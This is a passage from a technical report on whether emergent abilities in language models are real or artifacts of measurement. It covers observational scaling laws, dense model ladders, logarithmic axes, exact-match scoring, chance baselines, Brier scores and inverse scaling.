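Researchers can also fill gaps without training anything, by pooling public models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from 21 families. Some families get more ability out of the same compute than others, so Ruan and colleagues did not simply plot all the models against compute. They built a common capability scale:

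1. They gathered each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97 percent of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80 percent.
3. They checked that, within each family, the first combination rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
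4. For each new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy A from the three combinations S₁, S₂ and S₃:

log(A / (1 − A)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α.

For their plots, they converted the result into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well.

Ruan and colleagues then tested four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, accuracy followed a smooth S-curve. Curves fitted only to weaker models predicted stronger models' scores well, and much better than training compute did.

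For the two language tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then tested it on the other 30. Too many of those 47 models already scored nearly perfectly on the arithmetic tasks, which would have made the forecast trivial. For those tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of the original, about 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs, close to what the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 used. They also removed a mathematics benchmark from the common scale because it might test the same skill. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and by September they had tested them on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They report that the forecasts held up.

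Pooling could still smooth over a real break. Suppose every family jumps from 0 to 90 percent at one exact point, but errors in the common scale scatter those points over a tenfold range. The average score would then climb gradually, and an S-curve would fit it well. Because an S-curve is always smooth, a good fit doesn't rule out a break. The break would still show in the individual scores, which would all be either 0 or 90 percent. Large prediction errors in the middle of the rise would also suggest a break. Low errors on strong models are less informative, since a model well past the rise will score high whether or not there was a break.

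The common scale could also hide a break in an underlying skill if that break raised the benchmark scores that make up the scale. Models on either side of the break would then move apart along the horizontal axis, and the rise would look gentler. Removing the mathematics benchmark reduces this risk for arithmetic but may not eliminate it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for test questions leaking into training data, or for differences in efficiency within a family. They also found that the choice of training data affects how much models gain from writing out their reasoning. The Phi family, which trains on synthetic text, began to benefit earlier than other families but improved more slowly.

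The study therefore provides good evidence that these four abilities are predictable across public models. Its evidence that no single family has a break is weaker, because most families have only a few sizes, which leaves gaps between them.

### Denser ladders from a single recipe

A ladder is a series of models that differ only in scale, and a dense ladder avoids the problems of pooling. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* describes one of the densest ladders with measured task scores. It covers 130 training runs at 48 compute budgets, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 12 benchmarks. By comparison, GPT-3 had eight model sizes and PaLM had three.

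After a correction for guessing, −log(accuracy) fell as a power law in compute, so accuracy followed an S-shaped curve of the same kind as in the PassUntil tests. Fits to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest average error on any benchmark was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics. A formula that allowed the curve to bend at one point had a slightly larger overall average error of 2.5 points. A large jump in the forecast range would have made these predictions inaccurate.

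But the fits left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were noisy. The fits therefore provide little evidence about how the rise begins, which is the subject of many claims of emergence.

Most other ladders serve different purposes:

- The Chinchilla experiments produced 245 data points for models from 57 million to 16 billion parameters, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), but these record loss, not task scores.
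- *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes models from 40 million to 16 billion parameters that Meta used to forecast the benchmark scores of its flagship. To link loss to accuracy, Meta also had to use older models trained with more compute.
- *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models costing about 1 percent of the target's compute to predict task scores for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on questions in multiple-choice format was harder to extrapolate.

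Some studies still test only a few model sizes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) calls gradual improvement in emotional calibration "definitively falsified" because neighboring models differed by more than a set threshold. Its only series of known sizes consists of three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The paper itself says that fitting a curve with a break takes at least five models. Whether neighbors pass the threshold also depends partly on how far apart they are in size, since even a gentle slope produces a large difference across a wide enough gap.

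The BIG-Bench formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to flag possible jumps also depends on which model sizes were tested, because it divides by the typical gain between neighboring sizes. In the worked example above, it gives 36 for the four sizes and 23 for the twelve, although the underlying curve is the same.

### What intermediate sizes cost

Filling a gap between model sizes can take less compute than repeating the largest run. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, training compute grows as the square of model size, by the 6 × N × D estimate. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of models this way, with 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and about 100 tokens per parameter. In GPT-3 and PaLM, every size trained on the same number of tokens, so compute grew only in proportion to size. The table gives the compute needed to add three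 models below the largest, each smaller than the one above it by a factor of 1.78 (a quarter of a decade).

| Size relative to the largest model | Cost if tokens grow with size | Cost if tokens stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 32% | 56% |
| 0.32 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.18 | 3% | 18% |
| All three | 45% | 106% |

Training the largest model again costs as much as the first run, whether or not training tokens grow with model size. A repeat run shows whether that model's score would recur, but it adds no new size. When tokens grow with size, the three intermediate models together cost less than half as much as the largest, and adding ever smaller models at the same spacing would never raise the total above about 46 percent of the largest model's cost.

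If every model is trained on the same number of tokens, training three new sizes costs slightly more than repeating the largest run, but one or two may be enough. A GPT-3 model with 48 billion parameters would have cost about 27 percent as much as the largest run, and a PaLM model with 183 billion, in the middle of the Word in Context gap, about 34 percent. Using fewer tokens for the new model would save money but change the training recipe, so the model might no longer fall on the family's curve.

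### Checkpoints as a substitute for sizes

Checkpoints require even less extra compute, because the training is already done and only the testing remains. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models and saved more than 30,000 checkpoints to find out which of 25 training corpora would produce the best large model. Partly trained checkpoints worked as well for this as finished models that had used the same compute.

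However, they did not use checkpoints from the middle of runs to fit the curve from compute to loss. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, usually shrinks toward the end of training, and this lowers the loss further. A model halfway through a long run therefore tends to have a higher loss than one whose training was planned to end at that point.

Models trained with equal compute can also differ in ability. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 500 million parameters on 50 billion. If an ability depends mainly on the number of parameters, the larger model may show it first, and if it depends mainly on the amount of text, the smaller one may. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models of different sizes at equal pretraining loss rather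 than equal compute, which may be a better way to match checkpoints with finished models.

Induction heads show how much progress within a training run can differ from progress across model sizes. An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measured when induction heads appeared in 35 models. The number of training updates before they appeared did not depend on model size, so the final formulas predict it from only the batch size (the amount of text per update) and the context size (the amount of text the model sees at once).

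Suppose an ability appears after 10,000 updates in models of every size. If all the models train for 50,000 updates, each run shows a jump during training, but the curve across sizes is flat because every finished model has the ability. If smaller models train for fewer updates, some may stop before reaching 10,000. The curve would then jump between two sizes, even though the smaller models would have gained the ability with more training.

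## How does a logarithmic axis change the shape of the curve?

A logarithmic axis spreads out the small models and squeezes the large ones together, so steady growth can look like a flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 units of compute is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. Most published scaling curves use a log axis for scale. *Emergent abilities and grokking* even describes emergence as performance that is no better than trivial and then rises sharply when compute is plotted on a log scale.

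### A straight line that looks like a threshold

Suppose a score is proportional to compute. The table shows where four models would appear on a horizontal axis running from 1 to 1,000 units.

| Compute (units) | Score | Distance along a linear axis | Distance along a log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

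The four points lie on a straight line on the linear axis. On the log axis, the score reaches only 10 percent by two-thirds of the way across, and it gains the other 90 points in the last third.

The apparent threshold comes from the plot, because its position depends on the range shown. Removing the largest model and rescaling the vertical axis to end at 10 percent produces the same shape, with the takeoff at a tenth of the compute.

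Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) illustrates the objection with the line Y = 25 + 0.3X, where Y is accuracy and X is the number of parameters. If X is in billions, accuracy is 25.3 percent at 1 billion parameters, 28 percent at 10 billion and 55 percent at 100 billion. On a log axis, the models seem to guess on four-option questions and then suddenly learn to answer them, though anyone could have extrapolated the line from the small models. The article does not claim that real models follow such a line.

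### GPT-3's arithmetic on both axes

In *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs*, Carter (2023) called the jump in GPT-3's scores on the BIG-Bench arithmetic test a visual artifact, because the curve looked fairly straight on a linear axis. Wei had also tried a linear axis and still saw a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition (1, 8 and 80 percent) show how both descriptions can fit. The table compares them with scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each entry is an average gain in percentage points.

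| Step in parameters | Addition, per added billion | Addition, per doubling | TriviaQA, per added billion | TriviaQA, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 to 13 billion | 1.1 | 7 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 13 to 175 billion | 0.4 | 19 | 0.1 | 4 |

Addition accuracy rises faster per added billion parameters between 6.7 and 13 billion than between 13 and 175 billion, which matches Wei's spike, but it rises faster per doubling over the second range. Carter's description is also reasonable, since a straight line on a linear axis from zero to the largest model's 80 percent would pass through 3 and 6 percent at the two smaller sizes, not far from the measured 1 and 8.

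But the log axis can't fully explain the flat stretch in the addition curve, because TriviaQA has no flat stretch on the same axis with the same models. Its score climbs from 16 percent at 350 million parameters to 32 percent at 1.3 billion, 52 percent at 6.7 billion and 71 percent at 175 billion. A linear axis also distorts the TriviaQA curve. The score reaches 52 percent within the first 4 percent of the axis, so it appears to leap and then level off.

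Carter also tested whether the rise was predictable. An exponential curve fitted to the six smallest models gave 5.43 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 7.1 percent. This is a fairly good forecast, but that model is less than twice the size of the largest one used in the fit. An exponential curve also eventually passes 100 percent, so it can't describe the whole rise. It also conflicts with the straight line that Carter fitted to all the data.

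### What stretching the axis cannot change

Suppose the horizontal axis shows g(s) instead of model size s, where g is a continuous, strictly increasing function such as the logarithm. Each point moves sideways, but its score and its place in the left-to-right order stay the same.

If the score has a 40-point discontinuity at size s₀, the gap is still 40 points on the new axis. Sizes that approach s₀ from below or above still approach g(s₀) from the same side, and their scores don't change. The argument also works in reverse, because the inverse of g is continuous and increasing too. Switching between a linear and a log axis therefore can't create or remove a discontinuity.

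Steepness does change. By the chain rule,

slope on a log axis = s × slope on a linear axis,

with the log axis measured in natural logarithms. A straight line has the same slope everywhere on a linear axis, so on a log axis its slope grows in proportion to s, which creates the apparent takeoff.

Changing the axis can also move the steepest point. The power law that fits GPT-3's addition scores is steepest near 16 billion parameters on a linear axis and near 35 billion on a log axis. A gradual bend may also shift or disappear, but a sharp corner stays at the same model size because the change multiplies the slopes on both sides of it by the same number.

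Switching between linear and log axes can't create or remove a break in the full curve, but we only observe the curve at the model sizes tested. Carter's linear plot makes the arithmetic scores look smooth, but it contains no more models than the log plot, so it can't rule out a break in the gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

### Longer answers delay the rise

As the discussion of scoring rules explained, a longer answer shifts the exact-match curve to the right on a log axis without making it steeper. To see why, take the formula

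accuracy = exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

and write x for log10(N). The part inside the exponential becomes

L × (c/N)^a = 10^(−a × (x − log10(c) − log10(L)/a)).

The answer length L only subtracts log10(L)/a from x, so it shifts the curve right by that many decades (factors of ten) without changing its shape.

The same formula gives the width of the rise. Accuracy is 10 percent when L × (c/N)^a equals 2.303, and 90 percent when it equals 0.105. The first value is 21.9 times the second, so to go from 10 to 90 percent, N has to grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/a), or 1.34/a decades, whatever L and c are. If a is 0.5, this is 2.7 decades, or about 480-fold. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, a is about 0.92, so N has to grow 29-fold, from roughly 14 billion to 400 billion parameters.

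In the formula from Schaeffer and colleagues, exact match moves the rise in accuracy to larger models, and the range of sizes on the plot makes the rise look sharp. People often say that exact match itself sharpens the curve, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that ability rises sharply on longer sequences when model size is on a log axis. The table gives accuracy for a = 0.5 and c = 1 billion.

| Parameters (billions) | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
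|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 73% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 85% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues plot sizes from about 1 to 100 billion parameters, the range covered by the first three rows. In this range, the one-token curve is already leveling off, the five-token curve is speeding up, and the 20-token curve is flat before it starts to rise. If the axis extended five more powers of ten in each direction, all three would show the same S-shape. Between 10 and 100 billion parameters, the five-token score gains 40 points and the one-token score gains only 18. The one-token score made the same 40-point gain earlier, between 0.4 and 4 billion.

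The S-shape is also lopsided. Going from 10 to 50 percent takes 0.52/a decades, while going from 50 to 90 percent takes 0.82/a. A plot that ends halfway up therefore looks more abrupt, because it shows the fast early rise and omits the slower approach to the ceiling.

Slides for a Stanford reading group on the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate how a large value of a makes the curve steep. With a set to 10, the curve looks almost like a step, because the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes only 36 percent more parameters. The curve is still continuous, and changing the answer length would not alter its steepness.

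Answer length explains only part of the delay in GPT-3's arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, the largest model gets 80.4 percent of three-digit sums right, 25.5 percent of four-digit sums and 9.3 percent of five-digit sums, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). The five-digit score is close to the 8 percent that the 13-billion-parameter model gets on three-digit sums, so with two more digits, a model must be about 13 times larger to get a similar score. If a is 0.92, answers five-thirds as long should require a model only 1.7 times larger. For the formula to fit, each digit of a longer sum must also be harder to get right. This raises c, which again moves the curve without steepening it.

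### What a log scale does to the scores

On a logarithmic vertical axis, a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent takes up as much space as a rise from 10 to 100 percent. This makes growth near zero visible but flattens gains near the top. Going from 80 to 98 percent removes nine-tenths of the errors but moves the point up less than a tenth as far as a tenfold increase would.

A score of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, because log(0) is negative infinity. Leaving the point out hides a failed model, and replacing the zero with a small number can create a jump. If someone plots a small model's zero as 0.001 percent and the next larger model scores 1 percent, the curve rises by three powers of ten. The size of that jump depends on the number they chose to replace the zero. If the smaller model failed all of 100 questions, an accurate plot would show its score as anywhere below about 3 percent.

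The same problem affects averages of logarithms. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's mean log pass rate on HumanEval from runs with up to 1,000 times less compute. A single problem with a pass rate of zero would make that mean negative infinity.

Wei avoids zeros by plotting the error rate on a log axis, and reports that the curve keeps the same shape. But this axis makes gains easy to see near perfect accuracy and hard to see near zero. When accuracy rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, a hundredfold gain, the error rate falls only from 99.99 percent to 99 percent. So small models may have been improving at low success rates even where Wei's plot looks flat. The log(−log) plot used with PassUntil stretches both ends of the scale, though it can't show scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent.

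Plots of pretraining loss need a further correction. Zhao writes the loss as L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C is compute and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. When both axes are logarithmic, the plot is a straight line only if it shows the loss minus L∞. Otherwise the curve flattens as the loss approaches L∞, and a reader may mistake this for a change in how fast the models learn.

### Grokking on a log axis of training steps

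In grokking, or delayed generalization, a network learns its training examples early but does poorly on unseen ones until much later, when its test accuracy rises steeply. Researchers often plot accuracy against training steps on a log axis, which fits both the early learning and the late rise in one figure.

Suppose a network learns its training examples between steps 100 and 1,000, and its test accuracy climbs from 10 to 90 percent between step 30,000 and the end of training at step 100,000. On a log axis that starts at step 10, the climb in test accuracy takes up 13 percent of the width and looks sudden. On a linear axis, it takes up 70 percent and looks gradual, while the rise in training accuracy takes up less than 1 percent and looks instantaneous.

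The delay is real on both axes, because test accuracy starts to rise only after about 30 times as many steps as the network took to learn its training examples. But how sudden the rise looks depends on the axis. Each training step takes about the same time, so a linear axis is closer to what someone watching the run would see. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, that person would have about 70 measurements during the climb that looks sudden on a logarithmic axis.

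### Why forecasters may still want a log axis

Developers increase model size by multiples. Wei defends the log axis for this reason, noting that PaLM's sizes grow by a factor of about 8 and LaMDA's by about 2. According to *Emergent abilities and grokking*, GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters and about ten times as much data as the first GPT. That implies roughly a hundredfold increase in compute if both models made the same number of passes through their data.

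If a developer's compute budget doubles at regular intervals, equal distances on a log axis for compute also represent equal periods of time. The proportional score from the start of this section would take seven doublings to go from 0.1 to 12.5 percent, and only three more to reach 100 percent. Someone who tests each new model would see most of the improvement in the last few models, even though the score per unit of compute never changed. For a dangerous capability, this leaves little time to prepare, unless the tester has measured the early scores precisely enough to recognize the straight line.

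A practical check is to plot the scores on both axes and state the rise per doubling,

(score₂ − score₁) / log2(scale₂ / scale₁),

together with the two scales. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, this gives 7 points per doubling from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters and an average of 19 from 13 to 175 billion. An average over a wide gap can hide a faster rise inside it: the fitted power law gives 23 points for the steepest doubling.

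The rise per doubling also helps test the exact-match explanation. In that formula, if a is 0.5, no doubling of model size can add more than 13 points, however long the answer is. A 50-point gain from one doubling would require a to be above 2, which is more than twice its value for GPT-3's addition. A long answer therefore could not account for such a gain.

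## What do scores at or below chance show?

A score at chance shows only that the test has not detected any skill, while a score well below chance usually means that something is leading the model to choose wrong answers. Many reported jumps come from multiple-choice tests, where the flat part of the curve is at chance. Small gains there are hard to tell from luck, and scores can fall as well as rise.

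### What guessing earns

The chance level is the score that guessing would earn on a test under a given scoring rule. Someone who picks at random among k options gets 1/k of the questions right on average. On open-ended questions with many possible answers, chance is close to zero.

A test with unbalanced answers needs a higher baseline than chance. If the right answer is "no" to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "no" scores 70 percent without reading them. Random guessing still scores 50 percent on average, regardless of the balance. If small models answer at random and larger ones always give the most common answer, the curve rises 20 points with no gain in skill. The safer baseline for such a test is therefore the majority-class rate, which is the share of questions that have the most common answer.

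To compare tests with different chance levels, researchers often rescale the scores:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Rescaling for chance puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. If a model can identify the right answer to some questions and picks at random on the rest, the rescaled score is the share it can identify. For example, 40 percent on four-option questions becomes 20 percent. But if a model can only rule out two of the four options on each question and picks at random between the other two, it scores 50 percent, which becomes 33 percent even though it can't identify the right answer to any question.

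Rescaling only shifts and stretches the vertical axis, so it can't create or remove a jump, but rounding negative values up to zero can. If four models of increasing size score 25, 10, 25 and 60 percent on four-option questions, their rescaled scores are 0, −20, 0 and 47 percent. Replacing the −20 with 0 turns a dip and a recovery into a flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

### How high a guesser can score

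A model that guesses can score above or below chance by luck. On 100 four-option questions, its number of right answers follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 4.3. It will get 32 or more right 6.9 percent of the time and 33 or more right 4.5 percent of the time. A model therefore needs at least 33 right answers to score significantly above chance at the 5 percent level.

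That bar is too low if researchers try several prompts and report the best result. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If one guesser scores below x with probability F, the best of t guessers reaches x with probability 1 − F^t. The table applies this formula to 100 four-option questions.

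| Prompts tried | Right answers needed | Chance that guessing gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 38 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 42 | 2.9% |

A score of 34 would be significant for a single prompt, but the best of ten guessers reaches it 24 percent of the time. The formula assumes that the guessers are independent, but one model's answers to similar prompts tend to overlap, so the score needed for significance is probably somewhat lower than the formula gives.

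Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 sets of worked examples as prompts with each of six models on 16 BIG-Bench tasks. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and compression had weakened them. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 cases, but in only 199 did it beat a higher baseline, the average best score of as many random guessers as there were prompts. On a multiple-choice version of Emoji Movie, 11 of 18 results fell between the two baselines. The higher baseline matters less for strong models and few prompts. In published results for 11 models with ten prompts each, only 3 percent of the cases that beat ordinary chance failed to beat the higher baseline.

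Researchers should try the same number of prompts on every model in a scaling curve. If they tried ten prompts on the largest model and kept the best score, but tried only one on each of the others, the largest model's score would average about 32 right answers even if every model was guessing.

### What the floor hides

Suppose a model knows 5 percent of the answers and guesses the rest. On 100 open questions, it would get at least one right more than 99 percent of the time, which would be enough to show that it can do the task. On 100 four-option questions, its average score would be about 29, and it would reach 33, the score needed to distinguish it from pure guessing, only one time in five. A multiple-choice test would need about 850 questions to detect this skill four times out of five.

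The model could therefore make real progress from 0 to 5 percent while the plot looked flat. A longer test would reveal this progress, but not progress that leaves the model picking the same option. For example, if the probability the model assigns to the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong option stays at 0.35, the model gets the question wrong throughout.

### How wrong options affect the grade

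Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a smooth probability turns into an unpredictable grade. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could write.
2. Exponentiate it to get a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options. This gives the right option's share.
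4. Turn the shares into the all-or-nothing grade or into a Brier score.

The third step is the first to involve the wrong options. In this invented example, the probability of the right option doubles from one model to the next.

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options, each | Share of right option | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 50% | 1 | 0.34 |
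| Medium | 2% | 3% | 0.5% | 33% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Large | 4% | 3% | 0.5% | 50% | 1 | 0.40 |

The medium model fails because one wrong option gained probability faster than the right one. Someone who tracked only the right option's probability would not have predicted the failure. Switching to the Brier score doesn't help, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the effect in five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models and checkpoints of a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always went with a higher score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was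 the log probability of the right option. When the score also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options, only about 40 percent did. Switching to the Brier score changed the correlations little, and all-or-nothing grading lowered them again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The last of these drops is partly due to how rank correlation works. Even if the larger models in a family all get a question right and the smaller ones all get it wrong, the correlation can't exceed about 0.87. It falls below 0.75 if the switch from wrong to right comes among the smallest or largest quarter of the models. But this limit doesn't affect the fall from 90 to 40 percent, which happens before grading.

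These correlations describe single questions, while most scaling curves show averages. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel in an average, because the effect of a shift between two wrong options depends on whether either is likely enough to be chosen over the right one. Averages can still be predictable, as the dense ladder of training runs described earlier showed for models already above chance. The wrong options therefore explain unpredictable answers to single questions better than they explain a jump in an average.

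### Chance levels for continuous scores

Uniform guessing also has a fixed Brier score, which depends on the number of options and on the formula. With four options, a guesser who gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of options, which gives a different chance level.

| Score from uniform guessing | 2 options | 4 options | 5 options |
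|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Brier score, summed over options | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Brier score, averaged over options | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.16 |

A Brier score of 0.25 on four-option questions is therefore much better than guessing under the first formula and worse than guessing under the second. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, uses a third formula that counts only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. The chance level under this formula is also 0.1875 for four options.

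Unbalanced outcomes change the chance level here too. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when models will fail, scores forecasts by the squared error on a single yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome is "yes" with frequency q, always forecasting q scores q(1 − q). That is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but only 0.09 when q is 0.9, so forecasts can get a low score without any skill at telling one case from another.

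*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* argues that a Brier score can improve smoothly while a model is still no better than chance. On a test where the four letters are right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5. If a larger model gives every option 0.25, the score falls to 0.75, the chance level, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score was already falling while accuracy stayed flat, but it had not yet fallen below 0.75.

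The objection applies to one of the main pieces of evidence that metrics create jumps, the 2023 report by Schaeffer and colleagues that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* argues in an appendix that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing. That comparison covers four tasks, with 2, 2, 4 and 5 options, and uses the chance levels in the bottom row of the table above.

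This reply depends on a guess about the formula. The smallest LaMDA model scored about 0.25 on the Swahili proverbs task. Under the summed formula, guessing never scores below 0.5, so a score of 0.25 would mean this small model was already good at the task. The appendix calls that implausible and argues that the plotted scores are therefore averages over options. The inference is reasonable, but the appendix does not confirm it with BIG-Bench's own calculations.

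If the guess is right, the smooth curves still show that all-or-nothing grading made the improvement look steeper. But they don't show that the smaller models had any of the ability, since those models may only have become less overconfident. Researchers could check this using LaMDA's outputs, which are available through BIG-Bench. *PredictaBoard* explains that the Brier score can be split into two parts. One measures calibration (whether stated probabilities match how often things turn out true), and the other reflects how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. If only calibration improved among the smaller models, the objection would hold.

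The probability of the right option has a similar weakness when taken alone because wrong options can gain probability too, as in the LaMDA results described earlier. The appendix notes the same pattern in a study by Xia and colleagues. In that study, this probability improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks, but right and wrong options began to separate only near the end of training. The probability of the right option is the easiest measure to forecast, but it can improve long before the model gets better at choosing.

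### Why a score can fall below chance

Sampling noise is the simplest explanation for a score below chance. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 17 or fewer right 3.8 percent of the time. If ten models on a plot are all guessing, there is a 32 percent chance that at least one scores this low. A model that was guessing will usually score about 25 when retested on new questions, while one whose low score has a systematic cause will score low again.

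A model may also fail to answer in a form the grader accepts. Suppose half its replies are unreadable and it gets 40 percent of the others right. If unreadable replies count as wrong, it scores 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, although it can do part of the task. A larger model that had improved only at following the format could score 40 percent. To test for this, researchers can count the unreadable replies, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of reading a written answer. *ConfidenceBench* treats unreadable replies and refusals as random guesses, which would raise the score in this example to 32.5 percent. It keeps them in the score because dropping them would favor models that refuse mostly on hard questions.

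A consistent wrong rule can also cause scores below chance. A model that overlooks the word "not" will keep choosing the answer to the opposite question. On two-option questions, a score of 10 percent is as far from guessing as 90 percent, and reversing every answer would turn one into the other, so the model must be picking up something relevant. To test a suspected rule, researchers can list the wrong option it predicts for each question and check whether the model's errors fall mostly on those options. On four-option questions, random errors would be spread about evenly over the three wrong options. Researchers can then rewrite the questions so that the same rule gives the right answer, which should push the score well above chance.

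Questions can also be misleading by design. TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test on which Gopher jumped, draws on false beliefs that many people hold. A model that imitates what people commonly write may choose the popular error, and may do so more often as it gets better at imitation. A useful control is a set of questions on the same subjects that have no popular wrong answer. If the model scores well on those but below chance on the originals, it has the knowledge but follows the misconception. Test writers can also cause a low score by keeping only the questions that a particular model gets wrong, so a fair test of that model needs questions chosen without looking at its answers.

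Finally, the answer key may be wrong. If someone swapped "true" and "false" in the key to an easy test, better models would get lower scores. Having people answer a sample of the questions independently would reveal this.

### Inverse scaling and its reversal

These problems were the subject of the 2022 contest mentioned earlier, which offered prizes for examples of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher one. Each task needed at least 300 examples, and the organizers also tested the tasks on models that the contestants could not access. People who checked a sample of the answer keys for the organizers agreed with them on 98 to 100 percent of the examples, so wrong keys can't explain the results.

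McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- A model may repeat something it has memorized instead of following the prompt. In one task, a prompt asked models to copy sentences exactly, and larger models more often corrected the typos.
- It may imitate faulty patterns in its training text, such as common errors of logic.
- It may do an easier task than the intended one. For example, it may answer a negated question as if the "not" were missing.
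- It may draw the wrong lesson from correct examples in the prompt. In one task, every bet in the examples that was worth taking had also paid off, so models learned to judge bets by their outcomes.

The contest's models used up to about 560 × 10²¹ FLOPs of training compute. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used more than four times as much compute. Six of the 11 tasks had U-shaped curves, four still showed inverse scaling, and on one, performance rose with size throughout. This is a smaller share of recoveries than the summary by Anwar and colleagues, mentioned earlier, suggests. With one worked example in the prompt, the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat.

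Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that the smallest models guess because they can do neither the intended task nor an easier distractor task, that medium-sized models do the distractor task and so fall below chance, and that large models learn to ignore the distractor. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. They had only four PaLM sizes, and the reversals depended on including the largest. With one training run per size, a dip or recovery can also come from a run that happened to go badly or well.

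On several U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model recovered only to about the smallest model's score, or below it, and on some even the best model was near chance. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2022 or earlier, but they show how a plot that leaves out the smallest models can mislead. It hides the initial fall, so a recovery from 10 percent back to 25 looks like a new ability, even though the largest model does no better than guessing.

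### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide opposite changes. Suppose accuracy rises from 30 to 40 percent on the easy half of a test and falls from 20 to 10 percent on the hard half. The average stays at 25 percent. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) argues that such offsetting changes are why some multiple-choice scores stay flat before they jump.

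They tested 56 public models on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks: arithmetic, questions in Persian, Hindu knowledge, combinations of concepts, and analogies. To sort the questions by difficulty, they proceeded as follows:

1. They picked by eye the amount of training compute at which accuracy began to rise steeply.
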